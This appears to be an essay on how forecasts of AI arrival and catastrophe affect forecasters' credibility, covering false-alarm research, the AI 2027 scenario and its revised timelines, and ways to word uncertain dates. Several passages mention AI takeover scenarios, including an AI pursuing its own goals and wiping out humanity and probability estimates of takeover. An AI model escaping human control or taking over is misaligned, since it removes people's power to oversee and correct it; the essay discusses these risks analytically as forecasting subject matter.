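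The warning should define its milestone exactly, since researchers give very different dates for tasks and for occupations. Half the readers of each date could also receive a page of technical evidence, which would still leave 392 people on each side of the comparison between dates. The experimenters could then test whether the evidence makes the early date more credible, as the complaints about naive extrapolation suggest it might, though they would detect only a fairly large difference.

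The hardest part of such an experiment would be reaching the people who build the most advanced systems. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents to the 2019 survey had published less influential work and were more likely to be academics than non-respondents. In a check of the 2023 sample, people from industry were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. A test that relied on conference authors would therefore mostly measure the reactions of academics. To learn how the people building these systems react to a short timeline, the experimenters would have to recruit company employees separately and compare the two groups.

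## What happens to credibility when a forecast date passes

People can judge a new forecast only by how plausible it sounds, until the date arrives and they can check it. A leaflet that gives the year 2029 may therefore reduce trust in its publisher twice, first because the date sounds too early and again in 2030 if nothing has happened. An experiment that questions people minutes after they read the leaflet can measure only the first loss. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang told people to expect job-threatening AI in 2026. Researchers could now ask those people what they think of that forecast, but nobody appears to have done so.

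The earlier example of a reliable source and a promoter suggests that a missed date would reduce trust most among readers who had taken it seriously. After hearing the claim, the reader who gave "soon" a 30 percent chance saw a 27 percent chance that the source was reliable, and the reader who gave "soon" a 2 percent chance saw an 11 percent chance. If the AI then fails to arrive, both end up at 10 percent. For the first reader, a false "soon" comes from a reliable source in 35 of 1,000 situations and from a promoter in 315. For the second, the figures are 49 and 441. Trust therefore falls by 17 points for the first reader and by only about 1 point for the second, who had already discounted the source.

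### The "crying wolf" argument

In 2023, after leading scientists and company heads had publicly warned of extinction, some people who shared their concern worried that the warnings had succeeded too early. Their argument has four steps:

1. News coverage gives the public the impression that AI could cause extinction within a few years.
2. AI capable of that is probably more than ten years away, and perhaps 20 or 30.
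3. By about 2028, people will have seen AI's benefits and its ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 will look silly.
4. The period of greatest danger will only be starting then, so leaders will be hardest to persuade just when they most need to act together.

They concluded that warnings should admit that nobody knows the date and that it may well be more than a decade away. The case for starting now would rest on how long safety research and international agreements take.

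The second step is less secure than it was. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median date for AGI is still 2050, but AI has recently progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Todd found that even the predictions of AI company heads would have been a fairly good guide if "six months" was read as six to 18 months.

The main reply to the third step is that AI will keep doing new and impressive things even if transformative AI is 20 or 30 years away. The public will therefore see the technology becoming more important and won't feel that the warnings were about nothing. Others answer that impressive AI may reassure people. If they use it every day and it does them no harm, they may decide that the pessimists nearly held back something wonderful.

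Polls from 2026 fit the reply somewhat better, since they show widespread concern about AI. But people can be concerned about jobs or chatbots and still think talk of extinction was overblown.

### Whether any forecasts of catastrophe have failed

Defenders of the warnings also argue that critics who call them false alarms rarely cite a specific failed prediction. The well-known open letters of 2023 gave no date for a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, predicted that year that AI would become smarter than humans in five to 20 years, which nobody can call wrong until 2043. Other supposed failures were proposals to regulate AI systems above a certain size. Someone can support a precaution against an unlikely disaster without predicting it, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

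One defender asked Twitter users for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that qualified. This is weak evidence, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them already agreed with the person asking.

Even if the defense is right about the record, it may not protect anyone's reputation. Most people don't keep track of who predicted what. They may remember only that experts sounded alarmed about a new model and that life went on after its release. This can damage the credibility of speakers who never gave a date, as well as those who gave one but are blamed for someone else's.

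### *AI 2027* and its title

The most prominent dated scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In it, AI systems learn to automate coding early in 2027 and then speed up AI research until they are superintelligent by December. In one of its two endings, the companies keep racing and an AI with its own goals wipes out humanity in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down and its AI stays under control.

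The team did not think 2027 was more likely than not. In *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied the scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches the company's best engineer at any coding task and works much faster and more cheaply.

| Forecaster | Median date for a superhuman coder | 80 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
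| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Three forecasters from the firm FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median forecast of 2028 for AGI. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast" scenario. That implies about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast.

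The team set the story in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, 2027 was his mode, the single most likely year, which can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 18 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. This forecaster could honestly publish a scenario with 2027 in the title while believing there is a 72 percent chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of that year.

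Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a prediction. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says that the name made people focus on timelines more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the team's median forecast. He also thinks that many readers rightly came to believe that AI could arrive quickly, and that the scenario attracted far more attention than expected. A title such as "AI, probably around 2030 but possibly much later" might have prevented the misreading, but it would surely have attracted fewer readers.

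Some critics within the AI safety community objected that the title *AI 2027* drew attention in 2025 but would damage credibility that the whole community would need after 2027. Kokotajlo replied that the date was sincere. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* supports this, showing that his median was 2027 from December 2022 until early 2025. When his median moved to 2028, the team kept the original year, partly because 2027 was still the mode and partly because changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of work.

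The team's sincerity rebuts the charge that it picked a frightening year for effect, but not the objection about credibility, since an honest forecast can still be wrong. A better reply to that objection is that the exact year will matter little. If AI is transforming the world by the end of 2027, few people will complain that the scenario was a year or two early. If AI has stalled by then, a scenario titled "AI 2029" would not have looked much better.

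### How the forecast moved, and how the press reported it

The team has repeatedly moved its dates, sometimes earlier and sometimes later. The table gives the years by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
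| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035 |

The later dates made news in January 2026. eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End* (2026) described the team as "backpedaling". The AI Futures Project objected that several newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing its old mode, 2027, with its new median, 2030 or later. Kokotajlo's median had moved by two to three years since publication. Some newspapers also attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo.

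By then the team could also compare the scenario with what had happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 would become 32, so the scenario's 2027 events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, which the team did not expect.

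The forecasts then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic has become about twice as fast, mostly because of AI itself. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large contribution from AI was less than 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

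Someone who read only the January headlines would think the forecast had already failed, but its date is still to come, and its authors now consider it more likely than they did at publication. *AI 2027* therefore can't show how a missed date affects credibility, though it does show that a revision can look like a miss almost two years before the deadline. Forecasters who revise in public, as good forecasters should, may lose some credibility whether or not their forecasts come true.

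The fast reversal is also a reason to doubt the latest dates. A forecast that moves by years within a few months could move back as quickly, so a leaflet printed in November may be out of date by spring.

Some people who worry about AI have proposed that if the world still looks normal in 2028, those who expected disaster should take a break and ask whether fear had distorted their judgment. Others in the community replied that 2028 is too early to settle much, because many of them expect transformative AI in the 2030s, and the world might look fairly normal in 2028 even if timelines are short. A 2028 checkpoint could still be useful, but only for people who state beforehand what they expect to see by then. It can't test the community as a whole, because its members expect different things.

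### What false alarms do to later warnings

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied a simpler version of this problem in laboratory experiments that began in the 1960s. He warned people of a frightening event, such as an electric shock, cancelled the event, and then repeated the warning. People tended to react with less fear to the second warning. Breznitz called this the false alarm effect.

Findings on warnings outside the laboratory are less consistent. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false, which suggests that residents had learned to ignore them. But when JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed people in the southeastern United States, the local rate of false alarms did not predict whether they took shelter. Respondents also had little idea what that rate was, and people who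 don't notice or remember false alarms have no reason to lose trust because of them.

In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a resident of Carnation, Washington, says that after a series of false siren alarms, she would still panic at the sound but would now wait to find out whether the danger was real. Her account suggests that a false alarm can delay action without removing fear, an effect that a researcher who measured only worry would miss. One resident's account can't show how common this is.

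A single missed AI forecast gives people much less to learn from than a decade of tornado warnings. A tornado warning expires within the hour, everyone can see whether a tornado came, and the same agency issues many warnings, so residents can learn how often it is right. A forecast of transformative AI takes years to come due. Different people make different forecasts, and they may disagree about whether the milestone has been reached. AI that could replace a company's researchers would also probably exist inside that company before the public knew about it.

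Over several years, though, the public may hear so many AI dates that they start to resemble repeated alarms. A person who has read about 2027, 2030 and "within five years" may attribute them all to "the AI people", and each missed date would then hurt every forecaster's credibility. The tornado studies can't show whether people group forecasts this way, because official tornado warnings come from one source.

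The reason a predicted disaster did not happen should matter too. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored dates with only two digits for the year. Few serious failures followed, and many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. If governments or companies prevent an AI disaster, those who warned about it may face the same reaction. A warning that names the action needed to avoid the disaster at least gives the audience a way to tell a prevented disaster from a false alarm.

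### Ways to state an uncertain date

A speaker can give a single year, a range, a probability by a certain date, or a statement that an early arrival can't be ruled out. These options differ in how much trust the speaker risks losing when the date passes.

Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster's predictions are equally likely to be well calibrated or worthless. If they are well calibrated, the forecaster's 20 percent predictions come true 20 percent of the time. If they are worthless, the reader relies on their own estimate, a 10 percent chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030. The table shows how far the reader should trust the forecaster after that date for each phrase. The middle column contains guesses about how people interpret the phrases.

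| Wording | Probability the reader hears | Trust if the AI has not arrived | Trust if it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It will be here by 2030" | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| "As likely as not by 2030" | 50% | 36% | 83% |
| "A 20 percent chance by 2030" | 20% | 47% | 67% |
| "We can't rule out 2030" | 5% | 51% | 33% |

A reader might start out 50 percent confident that a forecaster is calibrated, and estimate that a worthless forecast of AI's arrival is wrong nine times in ten. If the forecaster gives a 90 percent chance of arrival by a certain date and the date passes without it, the reader's trust falls to 10 percent, because a calibrated forecaster would be wrong only one time in ten. If the forecaster gives a 20 percent chance, trust barely falls, because a calibrated forecaster who says 20 percent expects the AI not to arrive by then.

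The vaguest wording is the safest if nothing happens, but it gives readers little reason to act beforehand. If the AI does arrive, the vague wording earns no credit and could even look like a failure to warn. The 20 percent forecast seems a better compromise, because it risks losing 3 points of trust for a chance to gain 17.

Forecasting a range of dates mostly postpones the test of whether the forecast was right. If readers hear "between 2028 and 2045" and spread the probability evenly over those 18 years, only a sixth of that probability has passed by the end of 2030, and trust falls by 2 points. But newspapers tend to quote the earliest date in a range, and "as early as 2028" could become "2028" when the forecast is repeated.

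These results depend on readers remembering the probability, and the reception of *AI 2027* suggests that many won't. The team stated its uncertainty in a footnote, in its supplementary forecasts and in the launch post. In November 2025 it added a paragraph to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been the single year it thought most likely. Many people still remembered the number in the title. A communicator who wants to be judged on "20 percent by 2030" should probably put the 20 percent in the headline.

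No published experiment appears to have compared these wordings for AI dates, let alone returned to the participants after the date had passed. The nearest evidence concerns statistics such as unemployment figures. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range reduced trust in such figures only slightly, while a vague verbal statement of uncertainty reduced it more. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts that use probabilities or ranges. But the study measured trust only when participants first saw the figures, because a reader can't act on an unemployment figure and later find that the range was wrong.

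### Forecasts of capability and of catastrophe

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a series of public lectures in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people have no more power to stop them than one person has to stop the US military.

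"High risk" is too vague to check, but Christiano has also given figures, some about what AI will be able to do and others about whether it will take over.

| Forecast | Period | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | One year | About 33% | AI development does not slow down |
| AI takeover | Next year | About 10% | None reported |
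| AI takeover | Three years | Near 50% | AI companies do not take proactive steps |

The first forecast comes from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the second from *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), and the third from *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (EconoTimes, 2026). Christiano's one-year figures imply roughly a 30 percent chance of a takeover within the year if such a superintelligence arrives in that time (10 / 33). This calculation assumes that a takeover requires such a superintelligence and that both figures rest on the same assumptions. Someone could accept the capability forecast and reject this estimate of the risk that would follow, or the reverse.

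People who correctly forecast when powerful AI will arrive gain trust while there may still be time to use it, whereas trust gained by correctly forecasting when a takeover will happen comes too late to be of much use. A forecast of catastrophe can therefore damage a speaker's credibility but hardly ever improve it.

A quiet year does not refute it either. If no takeover has happened by November 2027, that is an outcome to which Christiano's 10 percent forecast gave a 90 percent chance. If none has happened by November 2029, the 50 percent forecast will look worse, but only if the companies took no serious steps. In the first ending of *AI 2027*, people lose control at the end of 2027, but the next two years still seem fine to most of them, so someone who remembered the scenario as "doom in 2027" would declare it false during those years.

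Audiences may not remember these distinctions. The subtitle of Wells's article, "AI will probably kill most of us", is stronger than Christiano's statement at the start of the lecture that it was reasonably likely that *many* people would die. People who remember the subtitle may count the whole warning as a false alarm if most of us are still alive in 2030.

A communicator could reduce this risk by pairing the catastrophe forecast with forecasts of capabilities expected sooner, which the audience could check first. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls for such intermediate predictions. It credits Anthropic with making a public forecast, but gives that forecast only about a 6 percent chance of coming true and notes that it could be more precise. Because the forecast comes due within months, researchers could use it to study the delayed loss of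 credibility. They would ask a sample of people now how much they trust Anthropic's warnings about AI, remind half of them of the forecast, and ask everyone again after the date has passed.
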